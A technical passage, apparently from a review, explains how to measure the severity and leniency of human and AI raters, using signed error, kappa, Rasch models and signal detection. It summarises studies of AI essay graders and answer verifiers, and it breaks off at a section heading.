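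How much effort people make depends on how much more they get for good work than for poor work. Suppose an employee receives a $1,000 bonus if the manager approves the work. If the manager approves good work 90% of the time and poor work 20% of the time, doing good work is worth an extra $700 on average. A lenient manager who approves all good work and 80% of poor work reduces this to $200. A severe manager who approves 30% of good work and 10% of poor work also reduces it to $200. But if pay rises by the same amount with each point on a scale, a manager who takes three points from everyone lowers their pay without changing what they gain by improving.

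School grades are closer to the bonus example, because they have cut-offs and a maximum. A student who wants an A can stop studying sooner with a lenient teacher, and Denning and colleagues point out that the same applies to a student who wants a B or a C. Strict grading can also make parents work harder. Figlio and Lucas surveyed parents with two children at school and found that they spent more time helping with homework for the child who had the stricter teacher.

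If a rater gives adequate responses the maximum score, a model in training cannot earn a higher reward for better ones. This is the closest parallel to the effect of lenient grading on students, though a model does not decide how hard to study based on the grade it expects, and it has no parents to help it.

Grades also give students information. Gershenson and colleagues note that lenient grades may hide what a student needs to improve or create a false sense of achievement. Students of strict teachers scored higher in later maths courses, which suggests that they learned something lasting, but none of the school studies shows whether this was because they worked harder or because they had a better idea of their weaknesses.

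People also interpret a rating according to what they think of the rater. Van der Beek describes a theoretical model by Kamphorst and Swank in which employees don't know whether their manager is a good judge. Praise can make them more confident and more willing to work if they believe it. A capable employee who gets a poor rating may conclude that the manager can't recognise good work, and put in less effort because effort is unlikely to be rewarded. An AI model in training learns from scores which responses to produce more often, but the usual training procedure does not let it discount scores from a rater it has reason to distrust.

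Bol's fairness explanation is the least relevant to models, because it requires employees to compare their rating with what they think they deserve and respond to the difference. Standard reinforcement learning has no such step, so a generous AI rater could improve a model only by changing which responses earn more reward than others.

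## How severity is measured separately from accuracy

A generous AI rater may still separate good responses from bad ones, or it may have lost some of that ability. To tell which, researchers have to measure severity and discrimination separately. Many studies instead report a single measure of agreement with human scores, and the most common measures either leave severity out or mix it with other errors.

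### Why agreement figures miss severity

Suppose an expert panel gives five essays 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 out of 10. A lenient rater adds three points to every score, and a severe rater subtracts three. A muddled rater gives the right average score but puts the essays in the wrong order.

| Rater | Scores | Correlation with panel | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
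| Lenient | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 1.00 | +3 | 3 | .31 |
| Severe | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 | −3 | 3 | .31 |
| Muddled | 7, 3, 5, 6, 4 | .30 | 0 | 1.2 | .30 |

Correlation depends on how far each score is from the rater's own average. The best essay is two points above average for the panel (7 against 5), the lenient rater (10 against 8) and the severe rater (4 against 2). The other four essays' distances from average also match, so both raters correlate perfectly with the panel, and would with an offset of any size. Rank agreement uses only the order of the essays, so it can't detect an offset either.

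Mean signed error is the average of the rater's score minus the reference score, and it gives both the size and the direction of the offset. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel. The muddled rater scores one essay three points too low, another two points too high and a third one point too high, so its mean signed error is zero. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) therefore reports mean signed error together with mean absolute error, which ignores the signs.

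Quadratic weighted kappa, the standard measure in automated essay scoring, compares the average squared difference between the two sets of scores with the average expected if the scores were paired at random. For the lenient rater these averages are 9 and 13, so kappa is 1 − 9/13, or .31. An offset lowers kappa, but squaring removes its sign, so the severe rater also gets .31. The muddled rater gets almost the same kappa for a different fault. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, one model scored 30 points above the human reference and another 40 points below, and both had a kappa of .38.

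Kappa also depends on the distribution of the essays' scores and the definition of the scale (*Beyond Holistic Scores*, 2026). If the five essays' scores had been twice as far apart, on a longer scale, the same three-point offset would have given a kappa of .64.

Comparing raters' agreement on scores with their agreement on ranking can suggest whether an offset is present. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector uses of AI, had three AI raters score the same 200 samples for each measure. Where the raters agreed poorly on the scores, they agreed about equally poorly on the ranking, so differences in severity could not be the main explanation. In the table, the muddled rater shows this pattern, while the lenient and severe raters combine perfect rank agreement with a low kappa. A study has to report a signed figure to show the direction of an offset as well. *Automated Essay Scoring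 Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) includes a standardised mean difference, which expresses the signed error relative to the spread of the scores.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Plain averages are enough when every rater scores the same work. Otherwise a rater with a low average may be severe or may just have received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which McManus and colleagues used for the PACES examiners, estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together. Linacre introduced it in 1989. In its basic form, the equation is:

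ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives a piece of work the score k on some criterion, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below. The other terms are:

- B, the quality of the work.
- D, the difficulty of the criterion. High marks for originality may be harder to get than high marks for spelling.
- C, the severity of the rater.
- Fₖ, the category threshold, which is the difficulty of getting score k rather than the score below it.

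The left side is the log-odds of the higher score, measured in logits. At 0 logits the two scores are equally likely. At 1 logit the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one, and each further logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a scale has three scores, 0 for a fail, 1 for a pass and 2 for a distinction. The threshold is −1 for a pass and 1 for a distinction. An essay has a quality of 1.5, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of a pass over a fail are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 + 1 = 2, and those of a distinction over a pass are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 0. A pass is therefore 7.4 times as likely as a fail, and as likely as a distinction. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so they are 6% for a fail, 47% for a pass and 47% for a distinction. The table repeats the calculation for a lenient and a severe rater.

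| Rater's severity | Fail | Pass | Distinction | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 1% | 27% | 72% | 1.71 |
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |
| +1 (severe) | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |

Raising a rater's severity from 0 to 1 logit lowers this essay's score by 0.40 points. A much better essay, with a quality of 3.5, would lose only 0.17 points, because it is so close to the top of the scale that most raters would still give it a distinction. The same severity in logits can therefore produce different offsets in points, and an offset can shrink near either end of the scale without any change in the rater's standards.

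The model can compare raters who have scored different essays only if their work overlaps somewhere, as the PACES examiners' work did because they changed partners. Without that overlap, no calculation can show whether a rater was severe or the essays were weak. Niu, Bradley and colleagues add in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that the estimates are meaningful only if the model fits the data. The model fitted Sunkavalli's data poorly because each AI rater's marks on the five criteria were too closely related, so Sunkavalli checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages.

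The model also needs a zero point. Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, set an expert's severity to zero and measured nine trained human raters against it. All ten marked 200 people's answers to 15 German listening-test questions as right or wrong. Eckes estimated the raters' severity, then ran a second analysis in which a mark counted as accurate if it matched the expert's. The raters differed in both severity and accuracy, although their accuracy was high overall. Accuracy in this sense differs from discrimination, because a rater who rejects answers that the expert accepts loses accuracy through severity alone.

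### Testing whether severity is constant

The standard model assigns each rater one severity for all work, strong or weak. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider this unrealistic when raters favour or penalise particular people, and they add a term for each combination of rater and person. The standard model also assumes that all raters use the same thresholds and are equally consistent. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, point out that it fits badly when some raters overuse a few scores, and they give each rater separate thresholds and a separate consistency. Leaving out such terms can distort the severity estimate itself, as *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* found for raters whose severity differs between score categories.

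Researchers test whether a rater's severity is constant by adding a term that lets it differ between kinds of work or criteria, and checking whether that term is reliably different from zero. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this test to nine language models that answered ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values from human ratings, which put the models' severity on the human scale. A severe rater here is less likely to call a comment hateful. Severity differed significantly from the model's overall level in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. It also did so in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and the group that the comment was about, so a single severity figure for one of these models would hide a good deal of variation.

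The same method can measure the effect of changing the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, one model's severity rose by about 0.6 logits, which cut its odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers by a factor of 1.84.

### How noisy human scores can imitate range compression

One way to test whether severity changes with essay quality is to group essays by their human scores and compare the AI and human scores in each group. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, the AI raters scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it. This suggests that the AI raters were lenient with weak essays and severe with strong ones, but errors in the human scores would produce the same pattern even if the AI raters were equally severe with all essays.

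The reason is regression to the mean. The essays with the lowest human scores include some that a marker scored too low by mistake, and the essays with the highest scores include some that a marker scored too high. A rater that doesn't repeat those mistakes will look lenient on the first group and severe on the second.

Suppose four essays deserve a 4 and four deserve an 8. A human marker scores half the essays at each level two points too high and the other half two points too low. A second human makes errors of the same size, independently of the first. The AI rater gives every essay the score it deserves.

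| First human's score | Number of essays | AI rater's average | Second human's average | AI minus first human | AI minus second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | +2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |

Compared with the first human, a perfect rater looks two points too lenient on weak essays and two points too severe on strong ones. Sorting the essays by the first human's scores but comparing the rater with the second human removes this apparent bias, because the second human's errors are unrelated to the sorting. Real compression would still show up. If the AI rater gave 5 to the weaker essays and 7 to the stronger ones, comparing it with the second human would correctly show errors of +1 and −1, while comparing it with the first would show +3 and −3.

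Sunkavalli could not run this check on the Brazilian essays, which have only one human score each, but ran it on four sets of English essays with two trained raters. Compression remained in two sets, was absent in a third and reversed in the fourth. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the first human rater with the second. In the two sets with compression, the slope ran in the opposite direction, so noise in the sorting does not explain the compression there. The Brazilian figures are therefore best read as upper limits.

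The check works only if the two human scores are independent. If the second marker has seen the first score, or both markers overrate long essays, the second score will contain some of the same errors as the first. Averaging the two scores and using the average for both sorting and comparison would reduce the noise but not remove the problem.

### Dividing up the variation in scores

Generalizability theory estimates how much each source of variation in scores contributes to the total variance. In the simplest design, every rater scores every essay more than once. Differences between essays' averages then reflect quality, and differences between raters' averages reflect severity. A third component, the interaction between rater and essay, covers disagreements about particular essays that remain after allowing for each rater's overall severity. The rest is variation between a rater's repeated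 scores of the same essay.

Sunkavalli's AI raters each scored every Brazilian essay three times:

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Essays answering the same question | 56.7% |
| Raters' overall severity | 16.7% |
| Rater and essay together | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring | 7.8% |
| Essay questions | 3.5% |
| Rater and essay question together | 1.0% |

Subtracting each rater's offset could remove the 16.7% due to overall severity, but not the 14.3% due to disagreement about particular essays. Both percentages are specific to this set of essays and raters. If the essays were more varied, severity would account for a smaller share even if the raters were just as severe.

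A study with one AI rater and one prompt can't estimate a component for raters. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. A common reliability statistic, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was .5223 for the model's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones. The .52 therefore can't be read as the AI rater's reliability, since a rater that never errs would get nearly the same figure. In simulations, Zhu kept the error rate constant and moved the statistic from .01 to .68 by changing only the set of answers.

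Measured against the correct verdicts, the model accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. It was clearly lenient, even though its total scores correlated at .921 with the correct ones.

### Pass and fail verdicts

For verdicts like these, signal detection theory separates discrimination from severity. It assumes that a rater forms an impression of each piece of work and accepts the work if the impression is above a threshold. Impressions of good work and bad work each follow a bell curve, with the curve for good work centred at a higher value. Discrimination is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. Severity is the criterion, c, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. c is positive for a severe rater and negative for a lenient one.

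Both can be calculated from the share of good work that the rater accepts, H, and the share of bad work that the rater accepts, F. With the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(93%) is about 1.5. The next table shows one rater with a d′ of 1.5 and three different thresholds.

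| Threshold | c | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Difference, before rounding | Accuracy if half the work is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −0.75 | 93% | 50% | 0.43 | 72% |
| Neutral | 0 | 77% | 23% | 0.55 | 77% |
| Severe | +0.75 | 50% | 7% | 0.43 | 72% |

The rater distinguishes good work from bad equally well in all three rows, but a verdict carries less information when the threshold is far from the middle. Half of the bad work passes under the lenient threshold, which makes a pass weaker evidence of good work, and half of the good work fails under the severe one, which makes a failure weaker evidence of bad work. Both thresholds shrink the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad work, which determined the value of good work in the $1,000 bonus example, from 0.55 to 0.43.

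A severe or lenient threshold is sometimes better than a neutral one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common good work is and how serious each kind of error is. If 90% of the work is bad and both kinds of error are equally serious, a rater with a d′ of 1.5 makes the best decisions with a severe threshold, a c of about 1.5, which accepts 24% of the good work and 1% of the bad.

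In a small test, a rater may accept every good piece, say ten out of ten, which makes H 100% and d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

Some studies use simpler measures. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a rater's errors that are false acceptances. They compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to hard exam questions. Accuracy was always between 92.7% and 98.3%, but on some of the less clear-cut answers, one model's errors were all false acceptances and other models' were all false rejections. The measure works well for comparing raters on the same answers but less well for comparing studies, because it depends on the mix of good and bad work. The neutral rater in the table would have a leniency of 50% if half the work were good, but only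 10% if nine-tenths of it were.

A single error rate is even easier to misread. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three language models check solutions to maths problems. In some trials, the context included an earlier exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. The false rejection rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower in these trials than in trials with an unrelated exchange of the same length. It was lower for all three models and all five wordings of the prompt.

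The fall could have come from better checking or from a greater willingness to accept solutions. To find out which, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also gave the models solutions with known errors. They found that the models had mainly become more lenient. The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and in 13 of them the change was still significant after correcting for the number of tests. The change in d′ was not significant in any combination, although the test for d′ was only half as sensitive. The greater leniency was not necessarily harmful, since most of the false rejections that the researchers examined by hand were plain mistakes.

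Changing a model's settings can also affect both discrimination and the threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the threshold. In 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature moved the threshold and also changed how well the models told correct answers from incorrect ones. An instruction to be strict could likewise do both, so a study of such instructions needs to include work known to be above the pass mark and work known to be below it.

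## How severe AI raters are without being told to be

An AI rater already has some severity before it is told to be strict or generous, so the effect of such an instruction is hard to interpret without knowing where the rater started. Several research groups have measured this starting point by giving AI raters ordinary grading criteria without asking them to be harsh or generous. Their results seem to conflict, since AI raters look much harsher than humans in some studies and more generous in others. Many raters that grade pass or fail also approve work they should reject.

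### Twelve raters in two languages

The most detailed measurements come from Sunkavalli, who added 1,400 English essays to the 977 Brazilian ones. The English essays come from a 2012 automated scoring competition, and each has scores from two trained raters. Sunkavalli settled the hypotheses and tests before collecting any data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction. Each model scored every essay at least three times, except that one of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study, so only eleven scored the English essays. The audit took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

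Eleven of the twelve models scored the Brazilian essays below the human reference. All eleven also scored the English essays below the average of the two trained raters in each of the four sets. The table shows how far six of the models were from the human scores, as a percentage of the scale.

| Model | Brazilian essays | English essays, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | +3.0% | −19.1% |
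| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | −2.3% | −11.6% |
| Qwen3 32B (Qwen) | −5.5% | −16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −13.7% | −31.4% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | −14.8% | −21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18.9% | −18.4% |

The two columns have different human references, so the order of the models is directly comparable between them, but the levels are not. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of twelve raters on the Brazilian essays and the sixth harshest of eleven on the English ones. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient rater in Portuguese and the fifth harshest in English. Whether either model counts as a harsh rater therefore depends on the essays and the criteria.

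On the English essays, the two trained human raters of each set differed in average score by no more than 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient of the eleven AI raters were 15% to 33% apart. The gap between the extremes is usually wider among eleven raters than between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which account for the different numbers of raters. By that measure, severity varied about 8 to 15 times as much among the AI raters as between the humans.

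These differences are large enough to change many pass-or-fail decisions. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli put the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and treated the second human rater's score as correct. The typical AI rater wrongly failed 66% of all the essays in the set, with individual models ranging from 11% to 86%. The other human rater wrongly failed 4%.

### How firmly severity belongs to the model

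A model's severity can change with the wording of the criteria, so measuring it once may not be enough. Sunkavalli tested how stable severity is by changing one thing at a time. Changing the temperature moved no model's average on the Brazilian essays by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Rewording the Portuguese criteria left about 95% of pairs of models in the same order of severity, while rewording the English criteria left only about 78%.

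Changing the structure of the criteria mattered more. In the main experiment, the models gave each Brazilian essay five separate marks. When they gave a single overall score instead, some became harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. For several models, this shift was as large as the one between the Brazilian and English essays, even though the essays and language stayed the same when the scoring format changed.

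Severity also depended on the quality of the essay in some sets. In the two English sets where compression remained after the check against a second human rater, all eleven models were harsher on better essays. The median model's error shifted between weak and strong essays by 0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5 in one set, and by 3.28 points on a range of 12 in the other. On a set of long narratives, the typical model instead favoured the better essays, by about 2 points on a range of 25. A school that tested its AI rater on one kind of essay could therefore be wrong about which students the rater favours on another kind.

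Sunkavalli also expected AI raters to show more halo than trained humans. The planned test narrowly supported this, but it compared AI marks on Brazilian essays with human marks on English ones. When both marked the same English essays for the same qualities, one of the two humans showed at least as much halo as any AI rater. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

### New versions of a model

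A company can replace a model with a newer version while the name and the prompt stay almost the same. Sunkavalli compared five such pairs of old and new versions on the Brazilian essays, and in all five the average score shifted by more than chance could explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
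| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 to grade writing between school years, its students' scores would have fallen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if their writing hadn't changed. The direction of these shifts is hard to predict, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next.

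Agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, also clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for the two Llama models was inconclusive. This contradicts Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. Someone who tracked only agreement might therefore notice a change, but would not learn whether the new version was harsher or more generous. All the models ran on one company's servers, so part of a shift could come from how the company runs the model rather than from the model itself.

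### Does severity mislead people who choose a rater?

Developers often choose a rater by its agreement with human scores. Because an offset lowers kappa, a good but severe model could rank below a worse one. Sunkavalli tested for this by estimating each model's severity on half of the Brazilian essays, subtracting it from the model's scores on the other half, and ranking the models by kappa before and after.

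Sixteen pairs of models changed places in the ranking, but the largest reversal was only .029 in kappa, and it would have had to exceed .107 to stand out from what random corrections produce. The test could not have detected effects much smaller than .11, so severity may still distort such rankings slightly. This is weak evidence that severity misleads people who compare models, though there is strong evidence that it changes who passes.

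### Why other studies find generous raters

An earlier paper, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), also found that humans were mostly more lenient than AI raters. Thirty American college students each wrote four short texts in Chinese. Two certified examiners and ten models that are now old scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6. The examiners' overall scores averaged 3.5 and 3.9, and the models' averages ranged from 2.5 for Gemini 2.0 to 3.6 for ChatGPT 3.5.

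The gap between the harshest and most lenient models was about 18% of the scale, within the range that Sunkavalli found. But the two examiners were about 7% of the scale apart, far more than the pairs who scored the English essays. So AI raters varied more than humans in both studies, but how much more depends on how similar the humans are in severity. Jiao and colleagues also found that severity changed with the criterion. DeepSeek V3 was more lenient than the average rater on whether a text completed the task (−0.30 logits) and harsher on language use (+0.54).

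Results from a British university suggest leniency instead. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays out of 100 on seven criteria. The researchers gave each version the essays in four ways. In six of the eight resulting comparisons, the AI marks were significantly higher than the human marks, which averaged 66.1.

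The most informative result is that GPT-5.1 Instant switched from severe to generous when the essays shared a chat. Its average was 3.6 points below the human average when it received the criteria and one essay at a time, but 7.3 points above when it received the same essays one after another in a single chat. GPT-4o also became more generous in a shared chat. Its average rose from 1.2 points above the human average, a difference that could be due to chance, to 7.1 points above. Kay and colleagues could not explain the rise and did not check whether marks climbed as each chat went on. Showing the models some human marks, with or without written feedback, still left them 2 to 5 points too generous.

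The gaps were wider on single criteria. GPT-4o was 16.1 points more generous than the humans on content in one condition and 8 points harsher on presentation in another. On individual essays, the AI mark for organisation ranged from 37 points below the human mark to 40 above. Much of this cancels out when the seven marks are combined, so a rater can have roughly the right overall average while being severe on one quality and lenient on another.

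The same AI rater can look severe on a course full of strong students and lenient on a course full of weak ones. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on marking at three British universities, compared Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the original human markers. The University of Cambridge gives the sample as 761 psychology essays, marked between 2022 and 2025. Every model scored an essay with a human mark of 75 several points lower, and one with a human mark of 50 several points higher. The models' marks matched the human marks, on average, somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s.

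The numbers on the scale can also affect a model's ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models rate about 1,000 short sentences for toxicity or positivity, and compared the models' ratings with the average of 10 to 15 human ratings per sentence. Most models were close, with a typical offset of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. But when the models rated toxicity from −3 to 3, their ratings averaged 0.31 points too high after conversion to the original scale. In the most extreme case, changing only the scale moved a model's average by 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. The researchers suggest that models read zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

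In the same experiment, each model tended to err in the same direction on both kinds of rating. So a model may have a general tendency toward leniency or severity, which a change of scale, criteria or prompt can strengthen or reverse. The offsets may also be smaller here because judging the tone of a sentence requires less interpretation than marking an essay.

### Scores drawn towards the middle

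In both British studies, AI raters gave weak essays higher marks than humans did and strong essays lower ones. Kay and colleagues estimate that the models gave about 66 to an essay that a human had marked 50, and about 67 to one marked 80. Only one human had marked each essay, so errors in the human marks exaggerate this pattern, as they did with the Brazilian essays.

Such errors in the human marks cannot easily explain all of the compression. In the most compressed case, the AI marks had only 28% of the spread of the human marks. Human error alone could produce that difference only if it made up about 92% of the variance in the human marks.

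*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a medical test. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a human scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. The researchers had several language models score 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score, with a description of all six levels.

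GPT-5 gave 57 of the 97 worst drawings a 1 instead of a 0, and 60 of the 100 best a 4 instead of a 5. The scale runs from 0 to 5, so any mistake on these drawings has to be towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on the same kind of drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle in 34.0% of its scores, compared with 25.6% for the image model. The difference is real but not large, and the image model had the advantage of learning from human scores.

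The researchers then tried to remove the tendency by changing the prompt. When they added thirty scored examples, five for each level, GPT-5 scored 52% of the best drawings correctly, up from 22%, and 41% of the worst, up from 35%. They also suspected that medical language was making the model score cautiously, but when they removed it, GPT-5 scored only 5% of the best drawings correctly.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learned from the human preferences used in their training to avoid extreme scores, but they did not test this. In their results, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5, which looks more like difficulty telling the two levels apart than reluctance to give top marks.

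The models differed in severity, even though they all tended to score towards the middle. The usual screening rule treats a score of 3 or below as possible impairment. Of the drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 would have flagged 19%, GPT-5.4 55%, Claude 4 Sonnet 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%.

### Longer prompts and stricter verdicts

A more detailed prompt can make a rater stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the prompt in their experiment with 600 exam answers, where raters could consult the correct answers. The shortest prompt contained little more than the task, while the longest added detailed instructions and principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Their measure of leniency, the share of errors that are false acceptances, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. It fell for nine of the ten models.

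Accuracy averaged 96.5%, or about 21 errors in 600 answers, and prompt length hardly affected it. With 21 errors, the shortest prompt's leniency of 81.3% means about 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections, not that the models approved 81.3% of wrong answers. The longer prompt's leniency of 52.4% means about 11 false acceptances and 10 false rejections. The longer prompt therefore changed the kind of error much more than the number of errors. Because the prompts differed in several ways at once, the experiment does not show which addition made the models stricter.

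The study also measured the models mostly against their own consensus. All 60 combinations of model and settings gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated those verdicts as correct and decided only the remaining 47 by hand. If nearly all the models approved the same wrong answer, the approval would not count as an error, so the figures don't include any leniency that the models share.

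Switching models changed leniency by 23.2 percentage points on average, compared with 18.1 for changing the prompt. Reducing reasoning had no significant effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient, and at least 96.6% of its errors were false acceptances under every design. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured them because they resembled its own work.

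### Which way pass-or-fail raters err

AI raters that return a verdict tend to be lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that check answers during training. Language models mostly err by accepting wrong answers, whereas programs that use fixed rules to compare an answer with the correct one mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because they may not recognise "0.5" as equal to "1/2". In one experiment with maths problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

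Some checkers are too strict instead. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers had made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, and such mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones. In another study, 61.9% of software tests written by language models were defective and rejected a repair known to be correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too lenient or too strict depends more on what it examines and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

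AI raters were even more lenient in a teaching experiment. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, 14 language models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

With the formulas for d′ and c, these rates can be separated into discrimination and severity:

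| Rater | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models checking feedback on programs | 96% | 75% | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Language model checking maths answers | 83.8% | 33.6% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 2.3 | +0.9 |

The models checking feedback were the most lenient and the worst at telling good work from bad. A stricter threshold would have caught more of the incorrect feedback, but it would also have rejected much of the correct feedback. AceMath-7B-RM was the best at telling good work from bad, and a more lenient threshold would have accepted many of the correct answers it rejected.

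AI raters also tend to be lenient when they judge open-ended work against a rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of a weak AI rater with a panel of stronger ones in judging whether answers met particular criteria. The weak rater had 10.3% false acceptances and 6.8% false rejections on medical questions, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones.

Models mark essays harshly yet accept wrong answers, which may be because the two tasks differ. A rater checking an answer will probably pass it unless it finds a mistake, so when it misses a mistake, it accepts a wrong answer. An essay has no default mark, so its score depends on how the model interprets the levels of the scale. Kay and colleagues suspect that models struggle with criteria that separate levels only by words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Models' essay marks are also compared with human marks, which may themselves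 be generous, whereas a maths answer is objectively right or wrong.

Leniency can also vary with the work being rated. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without access to correct answers that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It was also harsher on harder problems, rejecting 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. These figures come from fixed sets of answers rather than from training. If the same pattern holds as a policy improves, a rater that seemed strict enough at the start of training will accept a larger share of wrong answers by the end.

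## What instructions to be harsh or generous do to an AI rater's scores

An instruction to be strict may make an AI rater's scores less accurate as well as lower. In Bernardin and Pence's experiment, students who had learned to avoid leniency gave lower and less accurate ratings. To find out whether the same happens to AI raters, researchers need to measure how accurate the scores are as well as how far they fall.

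### Four ways to score lower

Suppose a rater gives five essays 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. A developer tells it to be stricter, and its average falls from 8 to 5. Each row of the table shows a different way to reach an average of 5.

| Change | Essay 1 (best) | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 (worst) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | every score falls by three points |
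| Compression | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | the gaps shrink and three essays tie |
| Pile-up at the end of the scale | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | the weakest essays both get the lowest possible score |
| Change of order | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | the best essay drops to last place |

In every row the scores fall by three points on average, so neither the average score nor the average change shows which of the four has happened. Which one it was affects how well the scores can be repaired. Adding three points to each score undoes the shift completely. Stretching the compressed scores would restore some of the gaps but couldn't separate the three tied essays. The two essays that scored zero can't be ranked from their new scores. A change of order is worse still, because the new scores are misleading about which essay is best.

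Instructions to be generous can have the same four effects in the other direction, with scores clustering at the top of the scale. Real raters often show several of these effects at once.

### A strict preamble on a programming exam

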